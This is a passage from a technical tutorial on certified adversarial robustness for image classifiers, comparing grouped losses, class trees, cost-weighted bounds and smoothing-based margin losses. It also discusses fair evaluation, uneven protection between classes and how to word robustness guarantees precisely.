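Wang and colleagues also test a variant called upper bound scattering, which replaces each zero with the largest margin possible in the ball. If the largest possible margin over "dog" is 4, the extra term shrinks from 1 to 0.02 and the push returns to 0.42. They say this preserves more gradients. They report an improvement of 1 to 2 percentage points from this variant and a similar aid for the tree, but on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 the variant lowered the clean error of the grouped loss from 48.56% to 43.66%.

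### Does the grouped loss take more computation?

Interval bounds need a separate pass for each radius, so the claim by Wang and colleagues that extra radii take no more computation does not hold for them. With two positive radii, each picture takes about four runs of the network instead of two. If the inner radius is zero, the inner term needs only the scores of the unperturbed picture, so the total is about three runs.

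The experiments used sharper bounds, for which the extra computation for using several radii depends on the implementation. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that works backwards from the outputs and carries one row of coefficients for each output. Splitting the margins between two terms leaves the number of rows unchanged. But the paper's software can also bound the whole loss as a single output. This technique, called loss fusion, made training about a hundred times more efficient on datasets with many classes, and Wang and colleagues used it. With loss fusion, two terms at different radii mean two losses to bound, so this part of the computation roughly doubles. The increase is still manageable and does not grow with the number of classes.

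### A tree of networks

The second method of Wang and colleagues trains a separate network, with its own training radius, for each split in the class tree. The root network classifies a picture as an animal or a vehicle. On the vehicle side, further networks narrow the choice until one distinguishes between car and truck.

The tree can return "truck" only if every network on the path to "truck" sends the picture that way. To exclude "truck", it is enough to prove that one of these networks sends every picture in the ball elsewhere. For a picture of a car, the root's certificate excludes all animal labels, and the certificate of the car–truck network excludes "truck". The radius table's entry for two classes is therefore the radius of the network that separates them.

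The proofs do not require each network to be at least as robust as those below it, but breaking this rule makes little sense. Suppose the root is certified to 2/255 and the car–truck network to 8/255. An attacker cannot turn a car into a truck within 8/255, but may be able to turn it into a cat beyond 2/255. The classifier would be better protected against the harmless error than the harmful one, and its overall label would be stable only up to 2/255.

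The routing must not depend on whether a certificate succeeds. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) shows what can go wrong in a cascade, which tries several certified classifiers in order and returns the first certified answer. Suppose the first classifier cannot certify a picture and the second certifies it as a cat. On a slightly altered picture, the first classifier may certify "dog". The cascade's answer then changes within the radius it certified for the original picture. The tree avoids this because its networks always run in the same order and the proofs cover the routing.

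*Robust and Accurate* (2022) describes a related design that routes pictures by difficulty instead of by class. A selector protected by randomized smoothing sends each picture either to a robust classifier or to a more accurate, non-robust one. The paper reports significant robustness on ImageNet with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

### Results with no guarantee inside the groups

In the main experiments, Wang and colleagues required the full radius only between the two top-level groups. The table shows their results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with the small network. Ordinary training of the same network gives a clean error of about 22%.

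| Training | Radius within groups | Clean error | Clean between-group error | Verified between-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 8/255 | 57.10% | 13.77% | 24.60% |
| Grouped loss | None | 43.66% | 9.47% | 25.32% |
| Tree, every network robust | 8/255 | 58.75% | 11.66% | 20.28% |
| Tree, only the root robust | None | 26.21% | 11.66% | 20.28% |

The grouped loss lowered clean error by 13 points but slightly raised the verified error between groups. It mainly recovered accuracy within the groups and did not make the network more robust between animals and vehicles.

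The two trees share the same root, so they have the same between-group errors. When every network in the tree was robust, clean error was no lower than with a single uniform network. The drop to 26.21% therefore comes from removing robustness below the root. The resulting tree has a robust classifier that separates animals from vehicles, followed by ordinary networks. A very small perturbation can probably make it classify a cat as a dog, even when an attacker cannot make it classify the cat as a truck.

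Wang and colleagues used trees of this kind for all three of their main reported gains of 9.63 points on Fashion-MNIST, 30.89 on CIFAR-10 and 26.32 on CIFAR-100. These trees give no guarantee within their final groups.

The tree also uses more parameters. For CIFAR-10, its nine networks have about 3.0 million in total, compared with 0.34 million for the single network. A much larger single network did no better under uniform training, so size doesn't explain the gain. With nine networks of about 17 million parameters each, the tree with a robust root reached 20.04%.

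### Results with two radii

The experiment with 8/255 between the top-level groups and 2/255 within them is a fairer test of unequal radii, because most pairs keep some protection:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean error | Verified between-group error at 8/255 | Verified within-group error at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 2/255 | 44.25% | 58.92% | 43.42% |
| Uniform, 8/255 | 57.10% | 24.60% | 46.60% |
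| Grouped loss | 48.13% | 25.43% | 44.75% |
| Tree | 36.79% | 20.28% | 40.26% |

Compared with uniform training at 8/255, the grouped loss now lowers clean error by 9 points instead of 13, and the tree lowers it by 20 instead of 31. Training with the grouped loss gives a clean error between those of the two uniform networks and almost as much between-group protection as the stricter one.

The tree has lower clean and verified errors than either uniform network. Part of this advantage comes from the last splits, such as car against truck, which have no robustness requirement in the tree. Another part may come from specialization, since each network learns only one distinction. Wang and colleagues do not separate these effects, but one could do so by training the last splits at 2/255 as well.

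### Errors that add up in deep trees

Later networks in the tree cannot correct a mistake made near the root. If the root network classifies a cat as a vehicle, no later network can return "cat". If every network on a path is right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a path of three networks gives the right label 86% of the time, and a path of seven does so only 70% of the time.

CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, so a tree of two-way splits needs 99 networks and has a depth of 7. With every network trained at 2/255, the tree's clean error was 86.67%, compared with 68.98% for a single uniform network. The root network sent 23.71% of the images down the wrong branch. Assuming six more decisions per image, the other networks must have been right only about 75% of the time on average to produce the 86.67% error. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor performance of the networks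 near the bottom to a lack of data and unbalanced classes.

Their remedy is to cut the tree off at a chosen depth and replace everything below with ordinary networks that choose among all the remaining classes at once:

| Training on CIFAR-100 | Clean error | Verified error at the root split |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 2/255 | 68.98% | 38.72% |
| Full tree, depth 7 | 86.67% | 28.70% |
| Tree cut off at depth 3 | 59.23% | 28.70% |
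| Tree cut off at depth 2 | 53.94% | 28.70% |
| Tree cut off at depth 1 | 42.66% | 28.70% |

Each additional robust level raises the clean error. At depth 1, only the split into two large groups has a guarantee, and more than half of the remaining mistakes happen there. The verified error in the last column stays the same because it measures errors only at the root, so it doesn't reflect the protection lost at lower levels.

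### Similar designs without certificates

Ma and colleagues use adversarial training in a similar design, with one network for the superclass and one for the classes within each superclass. They multiply the probability of each superclass by the probabilities of its classes and return the label with the highest product, rather than routing the picture.

This weakens the protection between groups. Suppose an image shows a vehicle, and the superclass network gives "vehicle" a probability of 0.6 and "animal" 0.4. If the vehicle network divides its probability equally among four classes, each gets 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. If the animal network gives "cat" 0.9, "cat" gets 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the system predicts "cat". An attacker can therefore succeed without changing the superclass decision, which may explain why attacks on the whole system were stronger than attacks on the superclass network alone.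 On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, adversarially trained networks resisted 29.96% of the attacks on the superclass network but only 24.40% of those on the whole system.

Compared with a single adversarially trained network, the design raised resistance to between-group attacks on CIFAR-10 from 72.00% to 79.52%. On CIFAR-100, it rose only from 24.00% to 24.40%, a difference well within chance for 1,000 test pictures. Accuracy on unperturbed pictures fell from 84.31% to 79.80% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.62% to 48.53% on CIFAR-100. All the networks were trained at the full radius, so this design resembles the tree in which every network is robust.

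Ma and colleagues also adversarially trained a single network with a grouped loss. Under an untargeted attack, 81.12% of the CIFAR-10 pictures stayed in the right group, compared with 77.97% for the ordinary loss. But when the attack tried every label in the other group in turn, the network withstood it only 22.34% of the time, compared with 77.44% for the ordinary loss. A certified version cannot have this hidden weakness, because its verified between-group error already covers every attack.

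Adding a term for the groups can still help. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026), which studies models that match images with text, finds that adversarial training on individual classes gives poor robustness between superclasses. Its method therefore also trains on attacks aimed at superclasses, but it provides no certificates.

### Comparison with newer uniform training

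Uniform training has improved since Wang and colleagues' 2020 results. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* describes two developments. First, researchers found that training with sharper bounds produces worse networks than training with plain interval bounds, possibly because sharper bounds make the loss harder to minimize. Second, the leading methods no longer train on guaranteed bounds alone. An attack underestimates the worst possible loss and interval bounds overestimate it, so these methods train on a value in between and use a separate verifier to prove robustness afterwards.

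*CTBENCH* (2024) retrained several uniform methods with a common library. The table sets its results beside those of the small network of Wang and colleagues:

| Clean error on CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 2020 | 44.25% | 57.10% |
| Grouped loss, 2020, no guarantee within groups | 34.54% | 43.66% |
| Uniform, 2024 | 32.51% | 50.04% |

The 2024 figure for 2/255 comes from plain interval bounds, and the one for 8/255 comes from TAPS, which combines interval bounds with attacks. At 2/255, newer uniform training has a lower clean error than the 2020 grouped loss and still protects every pair. At 8/255, the grouped loss's advantage shrinks from 13 points to 6. It falls to 2 points if the grouped loss must also guarantee 2/255 within the groups.

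This comparison is rough because the networks differ. Wang and colleagues' larger network reached 29.96% at 2/255 with the grouped loss. A grouped loss built on a newer method would probably improve too, but it would need both an attack and an interval computation for each radius.

A new test should train the uniform and grouped versions in the same software and tune both equally carefully. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) retrained published settings in its own software to check that its gains did not come from the change of code. Published figures can also come from different verifiers or training lengths.

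### A cost matrix at a fixed radius

The third approach keeps one radius and changes which mistakes count. Zhang and Evans minimize

average clean loss + α × average of log(1 + Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ e^(−mⱼ)).

The clean loss is the ordinary loss on unperturbed pictures. In the second part, i is the picture's class, Cᵢⱼ is the cost of changing it to j, and mⱼ is the lower bound on the margin within the ball. This part first averages over the pictures of each class with at least one nonzero cost, then adds up the class averages. α sets the balance between accuracy and robustness.

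A cost of zero removes a label from the second part, so only the clean loss still separates the two classes. A cost C above 1 has an effect like requiring a larger margin, because C e^(−m) equals e^(−(m − log C)). For example, a cost of 10 has the same effect as subtracting 2.3 from the bound m. The radius stays the same for every pair with a nonzero cost.

This loss is closely related to the grouped loss. If the cost is 1 between groups and 0 within them, its second part matches the outer term, and the clean loss acts as an inner term with radius zero, except that it includes all labels.

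Zhang and Evans choose α on held-out pictures. They look for the lowest error on the protected changes while keeping clean error below 4% on MNIST or 35% on CIFAR-10. The table gives a selection of their results, at a radius of 0.2 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. "Unproved" is the share of pictures in the protected classes without a full proof against the labels that count:

| Protected changes | Unproved, uniform training | Unproved, with costs | Clean error with costs |
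|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: 4 to 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% | 3.00% |
| MNIST: 8 to any digit | 22.28% | 5.75% | 3.37% |
| MNIST: any digit to 1 | 2.23% | 0.14% | 3.29% |
| MNIST: even digits to any digit | 13.13% | 9.44% | 2.82% |
| CIFAR-10: frog to bird | 19.90% | 1.20% | 27.88% |
| CIFAR-10: dog to any class | 57.20% | 28.90% | 30.69% |
| CIFAR-10: animals to vehicles | 16.67% | 7.42% | 26.65% |
| CIFAR-10: vehicles to animals | 12.07% | 8.00% | 27.60% |

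The uniform networks had clean errors of 3.39% on MNIST and 31.80% on CIFAR-10. Training can reduce the error more when the matrix protects fewer changes. The unproved share fell by about 90% for a single pair, but by only 28% for all changes that start from an even digit.

The drop in clean error is harder to interpret. The uniform baseline uses only the robust loss, with no separate clean loss and no α, so the new loss differs from it in the clean loss as well as the costs. The clean loss alone might account for much of the gain in accuracy. Nurlanov and colleagues saw a large improvement from giving unperturbed images extra weight in uniform training. A fairer baseline would use the same formula with a cost of 1 for every change and α chosen separately. The lower unproved shares are more likely to come from the costs, since extra weight on clean accuracy usually reduces robustness.

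Zhang and Evans had to approximate the bounds with random projections during training, even for a six-layer network on CIFAR-10, and they call their models toy models.

### Enlarging the radii of a smoothed classifier

Xin and colleagues apply costs to randomized smoothing, which works with larger networks. They train the network to enlarge the pairwise and groupwise radii directly. Because these radii depend on vote counts, which do not change smoothly with the network's weights, they replace each label's share of the votes with the average probability that the network gives that label on noisy copies of the input.

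The loss has three parts:

1. An ordinary classification loss on noisy pictures of all classes.
2. A margin loss for pictures whose misclassification has no cost, based on their certified radius.
3. A margin loss for sensitive pictures, based on the pairwise radius against each harmful label and multiplied by its cost.

The margin loss equals a threshold minus the radius if the radius lies between zero and the threshold, and zero otherwise. It therefore trains the network to enlarge the radius of pictures it classifies correctly but with too small a radius. Only the classification loss applies to misclassified pictures. On CIFAR-10, a threshold of 4 for ordinary pictures and 16 for sensitive ones worked well. The higher threshold puts more emphasis on enlarging the radii of sensitive pictures.

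The next table gives the share of sensitive CIFAR-10 images with a certified L2 radius above 0.5 against all harmful labels. "Reweighted" is a simpler method that trains on attacked noisy images and weights the sensitive classes slightly more, usually by a factor of 1.1.

| Harmful changes | Best method that ignores costs | Reweighted | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat to any class | 27.3% | 53.5% | 54.8% |
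| Bird or deer to any class | 30.2% | 43.3% | 46.8% |
| Cat to bird, deer or dog | 45.2% | 75.3% | 80.4% |
| Cat to dog | 58.0% | 80.4% | 92.4% |

Overall accuracy stayed at about 67% with the margin loss, similar to the other methods. In most rows, reweighting accounts for most of the gain, so it is worth trying first. The margin loss has a clear advantage when only one wrong label matters.

The designer can increase robustness by giving up some accuracy. When Xin and colleagues raised the weights of the two margin losses from 1 to 6, the certified share of cats rose from 22% to 81%, while overall accuracy fell from 69% to 58%. They chose a weight of 3 for the main experiments.

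The margin-loss method and the older method of Zhang and Evans certified similar shares of cats against being classified as dogs at an L2 radius of 0.25 (93.5% and 92.4%), but overall accuracy was 80.9% with the margin loss and 61.2% with the older method. The guarantees differ, however, because smoothing certifies only the majority vote, and only with high probability.

### Errors that move to other classes

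Overall accuracy can stay the same while accuracy on individual classes changes a lot. When Xin and colleagues protected cats against every other label, the network predicted "cat" much more often. The clean error for cats fell from 40.1% to 11.1%, but the share of dogs labelled as cats rose from 13.6% to 44.3%. Although the share of dogs given other wrong labels fell from 17.4% to 9.2%, more than half of the dogs were now misclassified.

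Xin and colleagues consider this acceptable because mistakes on dogs have a cost of zero in this experiment. In practice, whether it is acceptable depends on whether a cost of zero means that a mistake is harmless or only that no attacker would want to cause it. In the second case, ordinary mistakes may still matter, so the designer should set a maximum clean error for each class as well as overall. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) has the opposite aim and adjusts the training labels to reduce the differences between classes.

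### Skin lesions

Xin and colleagues also tested their method on HAM10k, a collection of 10,015 images of pigmented skin lesions. Missing a malignant lesion cost ten times as much as a false alarm. Recall is the share of malignant lesions that the classifier finds, and precision is the share of its malignant labels that are correct:

| Training | Accuracy | Certified malignant lesions at L2 radius 0.5 | Recall | Precision |
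|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 82.9% | 11.8% | 15.0% | 51.0% |
| Best method that ignores costs | 82.7% | 21.1% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Reweighted | 81.8% | 21.7% | 23.5% | 39.6% |
| Margin loss | 83.2% | 34.4% | 41.3% | 52.0% |

The network trained with the margin loss certified 63% more malignant lesions than the best method that treats all errors as equally serious, but it still missed almost 59% of them without any attack. The accuracy figures are not very informative, because only about 17% of the images count as malignant, and a classifier that labels every image benign would be right about 83% of the time.

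This gain came mainly from the network recognizing more malignant lesions. The share of recognized malignant lesions with a certified prediction did not rise. It was 83% with the margin loss and 84% with the best method that ignores costs. None of the gain came from a looser guarantee, because with only two classes the pairwise radius is the same as the ordinary one.

The labels need checking before anyone builds on these results, because the paper's description counts dermatofibroma, a benign growth, as malignant. It also lists dermatofibroma twice, once with 1,113 images, which is the number of melanomas in the collection.

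### Choosing a training method

| | Grouped loss | Tree of networks | Cost-weighted bounds | Margin loss with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Several radii, certain | Several radii, certain | One radius for chosen changes, certain | One L2 radius for chosen changes, with high probability |
| Training | One network, one bound computation per radius | One network per split | One network, one bound per harmful label | One network, with several noisy copies of each picture |
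| Largest dataset tested | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| Typical failure | Small gain once similar classes need a radius too | Mistakes near the root | Unprotected changes become easier | Mistakes move to classes without a cost |

Smoothing is the only one of these methods that its developers tested on full-size photographs. Xin and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 and skin lesion networks within a day on one graphics processor, and their ImageNet networks in one to two days on four. On ImageNet, the certified share of street signs rose from 70% to 84%, but overall accuracy was 53.4%, compared with 57.1% for the best method that ignores costs. For traffic lights, the reweighted method reached 78% and the margin loss 76%, a difference of one picture, because ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class. Xin and colleagues warn that the work can grow with the square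 of the number of classes if every change has a cost, though few applications need that.

The grouped loss is a natural starting point for small images when the guarantee should not depend on sampling, because it needs only one network. A tree, which should stay shallow, suits applications where the top-level decision matters most and mistakes below it do little harm.

The grouped loss and the cost matrix can also be combined, since costs change how strongly training enforces a requirement and radii change how far it reaches. The robust part of the loss for a picture of class i would be

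log(1 + Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ e^(−mⱼ(εᵢⱼ))),

where mⱼ(εᵢⱼ) is the lower bound on the margin over j within the radius from the table. None of these papers tests this loss, but existing software can compute it. The toll-gate table would need interval bounds at 8/255 and at 2/255. Its zero entry, from car to truck, would have a cost of zero and be left to the clean loss. Trucks labelled "car" could get a higher cost than animals labelled "car" if the toll operator loses more from them. Since the two vehicle classes would then have very different protection, the designer should check during training how many cars the network labels as trucks on unperturbed pictures.

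## Judging the gain and stating the guarantee

A radius table makes the test easier to pass, so the score can improve without any change to the network. For example, the uniform CIFAR-10 network of Wang and colleagues has a verified error of 69.92% over all ten classes at a radius of 8/255. Counting only confusions between animals and vehicles lowers the same network's verified error at that radius to 24.60%, a drop of about 45 points with no further training.

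Even a network that ignores its input has a lower verified error when it only has to separate animals from vehicles. Suppose it gives every picture the same scores, highest for "cat", lower for the other animals and lowest for the vehicles. No attack can change these scores, so every correct answer counts as verified at any radius. In the ten-class test, the network classifies only cats correctly, so its verified error is 90%. In the two-group test, it is correct on all six animal classes, so its verified error is 40%. The trained network avoids 22% of this baseline's errors in the ten-class test and 38.5% in the two-group test. It is better at separating animals from vehicles than at telling all ten classes apart, but by much less than the drop from 70% to 25% suggests.

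The same thing happens with randomized smoothing. Xin and colleagues tested plain noise training, which ignores costs, at an L2 radius of 0.5. When all nine wrong labels counted, 22.3% of the cat pictures had a certificate. The share rose to 33.6% when only "bird", "deer" and "dog" counted, and to 50.4% when only "dog" counted. Overall accuracy was 65.4% in all three cases. Training with their margin loss raised the last share to 92.4%. Of the 70-point gain from 22.3% to 92.4%, 28 points come from counting only "dog" and 42 from the change in training.

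### Separating the three effects

A relaxed network can look better because the scoring is easier, because it makes fewer mistakes on unperturbed pictures, or because it has become more robust between groups. For the CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 with no guarantee inside the groups, the three effects are:

| Improvement over the uniform network | Grouped loss | Tree with a robust root |
|---|---|---|
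| Easier scoring of the unchanged uniform network | 45.3 points | 45.3 points |
| Lower clean error | 13.4 points | 30.9 points |
| Lower verified between-group error | −0.7 points | 4.3 points |

Only the last row measures robustness. The first row is not an improvement, and the second is a gain in accuracy, which benefits users even when nobody attacks them.

The tree's 4.3-point gain needs another check, because Wang and colleagues may have tested the two designs differently. The tree passes if its root network sends every picture in the ball to the right group. For a single network, their outer matrix contains only the margins of the true class, so the true class must score higher than every class in the other group. They do not say explicitly which margins they used to score the single network, but they probably used these.

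Suppose that somewhere in the ball around a picture of a cat, the single network's scores are 5 for dog, 4 for truck and 3 for cat. Its label is "dog", which is still an animal, but it fails because "truck" scores higher than "cat". A root network that answers "animal" at this point would pass. Such cases could be common, since the uniform network already gives 43% of the unperturbed test pictures a wrong label from the right group.

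For a fair comparison, the tester bounds the margin of every class in the group over every class outside it. If at least one class in the group stays above every outside class throughout the ball, the label cannot leave the group. This takes 6 × 4 = 24 margins per picture instead of four for an animal or six for a vehicle, but only the last layer needs extra work. This test cannot raise the single network's verified error, so the tree's advantage is at most 4.3 points and may disappear.

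### An evaluation protocol

A fair evaluation needs three networks: one trained at the large radius for all pairs, one trained at the small radius for all pairs, and one trained for the radius table. After equally careful training, the same verifier should score each of them on every criterion. Wang and colleagues come close to this. Here are their results for Fashion-MNIST, with a radius of 0.3 between groups and 0.1 within them:

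| Training | Clean error | Verified between-group error at 0.3 | Verified within-group error at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0.1 | 15.40% | 99.98% | 23.31% |
| Uniform, 0.3 | 26.22% | 23.39% | 30.70% |
| Grouped loss | 20.12% | 25.10% | 28.52% |
| Tree | 19.49% | 21.59% | 25.95% |

The network trained at 0.1 is best in two of the three columns, but it has almost no certificates between groups at 0.3. A designer who doesn't need the larger radius should therefore choose uniform training at 0.1. A designer who does need it can use the grouped loss, which lowers clean error by 6 points compared with uniform training at 0.3 and raises verified between-group error by less than 2 points.

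The published results do not include the share of pictures that satisfy their complete row of the radius table. On CIFAR-10, with radii of 8/255 between groups and 2/255 within them, the grouped-loss network has a between-group error of 25.43% and a within-group error of 44.75%. These errors may fall on the same pictures or on different ones, so the share of pictures that fail their row is at most the sum, 70.18%. It is at least the clean error of 48.13%, because a misclassified picture cannot pass. For the uniform network at 8/255, the share that fails lies between its clean error of 57.10% and its ordinary verified error of 69.92%. The two ranges overlap, so the published figures are not enough to determine which network satisfies the radius table on more pictures.

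A complete evaluation would also report:

- The verified error for each pair in both directions, with the number of test pictures. If none of 50 pictures fails, the true failure rate could still be almost 6% (at 95% confidence). With 1,000 pictures, the limit is 0.3%.
- The clean error of each class, since training for some pairs can move mistakes to others.
- The rejection rate on unaltered pictures, using the transposed table, and the share of correct labels among the accepted pictures.
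- The score of a network that always gives the same answer, for every criterion.
- The results of attacks inside the relaxed pairs, where no proof limits the damage.

*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) reports the severity of failures under attack separately from their coverage. Severity is higher when a smaller perturbation causes a failure, and coverage is how many of the tested inputs fail. Suppose an attack makes one network classify 10% of cats as dogs at 1/255, and makes another classify none as dogs at 1/255 but 60% at 6/255. Which network is worse depends on how large a change the attacker can make unnoticed, so a single score combining severity and coverage would hide information the designer needs.

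### Why summary numbers mislead

Papers on randomized smoothing often report the average certified radius, which is the mean radius over all test pictures, with zero for misclassified ones. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a classifier that always returns the same label can make this average as large as one likes, given enough noisy copies. They compare such a classifier with one that labels 90% of the noisy copies of every picture correctly. There are two equally common classes, and the noise strength is 1:

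| Noisy copies per picture | Average radius, constant label | Average radius, right on every picture |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The constant classifier is wrong on half of the pictures, but it always wins beyond 200 copies because the radius grows steeply as the top label's probability approaches 1. Raising this probability from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy picture adds about as much to the average radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one.

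Sun and colleagues then deliberately exploited this. They discarded hard images during training, repeated easy ones more often and searched for noise that still fooled the network. On CIFAR-10, with a noise strength of 0.5, the average radius rose from 0.562 with plain noise training to 0.760, the highest of all the methods they compared. But accuracy at radius zero fell from 68.7% to 59.3%.

Pairwise radii would make such averages even less informative. The picture with a near tie between "cat" and "dog" had a radius of 0.02 against "dog" and at least 0.46 against each of the other eight wrong labels. The average over all nine is at least 0.41, but an attacker who accepts any wrong label needs a perturbation only slightly larger than 0.02.

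Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at a range of radii instead. For a radius table, one can multiply all entries by the same factor, such as 0.5, 1 or 1.5, and report the share of pictures that meet every radius in their row for each factor. This gives a curve like the usual one for a uniform radius and preserves the ratios between the pairs' radii.

But even this curve can be meaningless if the table is too permissive. If the designer puts all ten classes into one group and requires nothing within it, no label is forbidden, and every network has a verified between-group error of zero, even before training. Larger groups push the error toward zero in the same way. A useful score must therefore give more credit for a more specific answer, as certified information gain does for merged labels. With a radius table, the simplest safeguard is to report the ordinary verified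 error and the clean error next to the relaxed score. A network that scores well only because the groups are broad will do badly on the other two measures.

### Uneven protection

A uniform radius does not protect all classes equally either. Tian and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in which 71.6% of car images but only 25.3% of cat images withstood a standard attack. *GF-Score* reports a similar pattern in 17 published CIFAR-10 models, using a robustness score for each class. Cats had the lowest score in 13 of them and dogs in the other four. Models with a higher average score also tended to have a wider gap between their best and worst classes. Two ImageNet models had a positive average but a score of 0.000 for at least one class.

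Certificates from randomized smoothing differ just as much between classes. In *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a standard smoothed network for CIFAR-10. At an L2 radius of 0.25, its certified accuracy was 58.6% overall and 26% for the worst class. At a radius of 1.0 with stronger noise, the figures were 23.4% and 2%. Their training method raised the 26% to 30%, but the test used only 50 pictures per class, so the gain is two pictures.

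A radius table adds a planned inequality to this accidental one. If the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 are in separate groups, a picture of a vehicle has the full radius against six of the nine wrong labels, while a picture of an animal has it against only four. A picture from a class outside both groups would have it against all nine. Members of larger groups therefore get less protection, even if all the groups follow the same rule.

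The table can also make the classes look more equal than they are. If cats and dogs get smaller radii because they are the weakest classes, more of their pictures will pass and the gap between them and cars will shrink, even though the guarantee for cats and dogs is weaker. The designer can avoid this by reporting each class twice, once at its own radii and once at a common radius for all pairs.

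Unequal protection matters most when different people depend on different classes. A satellite classifier that separates forest from lake but neither from highway may serve a forestry office well and a road authority badly. The guarantee should therefore list the protection for each class, so that users can check the classes they depend on.

### What an attacker can still do

An attacker may be able to choose among the labels in a group once the change exceeds the smaller radius. If the toll-gate operator later uses the camera's labels to count stray dogs, the attacker can falsify the count by getting some cats labeled "dog".

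Overlapping affinity sets can leave more class pairs unseparated. In Leino and Fredrikson's EuroSAT experiment, every class may be joined with "highway" and "river", which leaves 17 of the 45 class pairs unseparated. For a single accepted picture, the damage is still limited because all the labels an attacker can produce within the radius belong to one affinity set.

The limit can fail if an attacker makes several changes in a row, because a certificate measures distance from one particular picture. Someone who changes a picture by 8/255, saves it and changes it by another 8/255 may have moved it by 16/255, which is beyond every entry in the toll-gate table. The system receives only the last version, so it cannot determine how many changes came before.

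Suppose, however, that the system checks every version and stops at the first one it rejects, and that no step is longer than the certified radius. If the affinity sets do not overlap, the label can then never leave its set, however many steps the attacker takes. Two neighbouring accepted versions have certified sets of which one contains the other. Both certified sets must therefore lie in the same affinity set, and the same holds for the next step. With overlapping sets, the attacker may find a path such as

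{forest} → {forest, highway} → {highway} → {highway, lake} → {lake}.

Of every two consecutive certified sets, one contains the other, so the certificates allow every step. After four steps, a forest has become a lake without a single rejection, although the designer wanted to keep these two classes apart. A given network may or may not have such a path, but the guarantee does not rule it out. A system that processes video or lets people edit stored pictures should keep the first version and measure all changes from it.

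Repetition is also a problem for randomized smoothing, even if the picture stays the same, because the error probability applies to each run of the certification algorithm. If that probability is 0.001 and an attacker can submit the same picture 1,000 times, with new noise drawn each time, the chance of at least one false certificate can be as high as 63%. The system can prevent this by storing the first result for each picture or by limiting the number of attempts.

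Finally, the attacker's changes may be limited in a different norm from the certificate's. *Position* warns that such mismatches can create an unfounded sense of security.

### Does relaxing the requirement hide failure?

One can object that a radius table makes a failure look like a success. The network still cannot prevent perturbed cats from being classified as dogs, and the designer has merely stopped counting these cases. The word "certified" makes this worse. *Position* argues that many users will take a certificate to mean general protection, and may then neglect other security measures. Few of them will notice that some class pairs have a radius of zero.

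The usual reply is that a uniform guarantee, though strict, covers so few inputs that users gain little from it. At a radius of 8/255, the uniform network of Wang and colleagues has a full certificate for only about 30% of the test images.

Both points are sound, and reporting both scores goes a long way towards meeting them. The 24.60% from the start of this section allows a finer division of the test pictures for the same uniform network:

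| What the proof shows at 8/255 | Share of test pictures |
|---|---|
| The label is correct and cannot change | 30.1% |
| Only the group is safe | 45.3% |
| Neither | 24.6% |

The second row gives useful information that is missing from the ordinary score, and publishing it isn't misleading as long as the first row is shown beside it. The system can use the same division, with the predicted label in place of the true one. It can act on the exact label where it has a full certificate, act only on the group where that is enough, and refer the rest to a person.

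This answers the objection for an unchanged network, but retraining for a looser guarantee is harder to defend. Some pictures may lose their full certificate, and the size of that loss is unknown because Wang and colleagues do not report the ordinary verified error at 8/255 for their relaxed networks. The case for retraining therefore depends on the lower clean error. It is convincing if that gain is large, the relaxed mistakes are harmless, and the designer reports how many full certificates the network has lost. If a relaxed mistake is harmful, the objection still holds, even if clean error is lower.

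### Wording the guarantee

Jung and Szyller point out that a single valid counterexample refutes a certificate, whereas an average accuracy under attack already allows for individual failures. A guarantee should therefore be worded precisely enough that a reader knows which counterexample would refute it. "The classifier is robust" is too vague because it specifies neither a perturbation nor a forbidden label. For randomized smoothing, the statement must also give the error probability. If that probability is 0.001, about ten false certificates among 10,000 would not refute the method.

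The statement does not need to include the radius of each picture. *Position* notes that attackers can use these radii to guide their search and recommends showing them only to people with trusted access to the model.

For the toll-gate camera, a statement could read as follows, with invented test results and a deterministic certificate:

> The camera labels pictures as cat, dog, car or truck. The guarantee covers changes of up to 8 of 255 steps in every colour value, and it applies only to pictures that the camera accepts. If the label is "car", no such change can have altered the label. If the label is "truck", the original did not have an animal label but may have had the label "car". If the label is "cat" or "dog", the original did not have a vehicle label, but a change of more than 2 steps may have turned one animal into the other. The guarantee concerns the camera's own labels, which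 can be wrong. In a test with 10,000 unaltered pictures, 16% of the labels were wrong, and 60% of the pictures were labelled correctly and proven to meet all the radii for their class. The camera referred 33% to a clerk. The guarantee does not cover rotation, blur, stickers or repeated changes that together exceed 8 steps. It is meant for tolls and animal warnings, and any other use needs a new review of the permitted mistakes.

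A misleading statement can contain only correct numbers. Someone could describe the grouped-loss network for CIFAR-10 like this:

> Our classifier is certified at a radius of 8/255 and reduces verified error from 69.92% to 25.32%.

The first figure counts all wrong labels and the second only those from the other group, so the comparison mixes two criteria. The reader will also assume that the certificate covers confusions between cats and dogs. A corrected version would be:

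> For 74.68% of the test pictures, a proof shows that no change of up to 8/255 in each colour value can make the classifier confuse an animal with a vehicle. Uniform training gives this guarantee for 75.40%. Our classifier gives no guarantee against confusing two animals or two vehicles. Its advantage over uniform training is a lower clean error, 43.66% instead of 57.10%.
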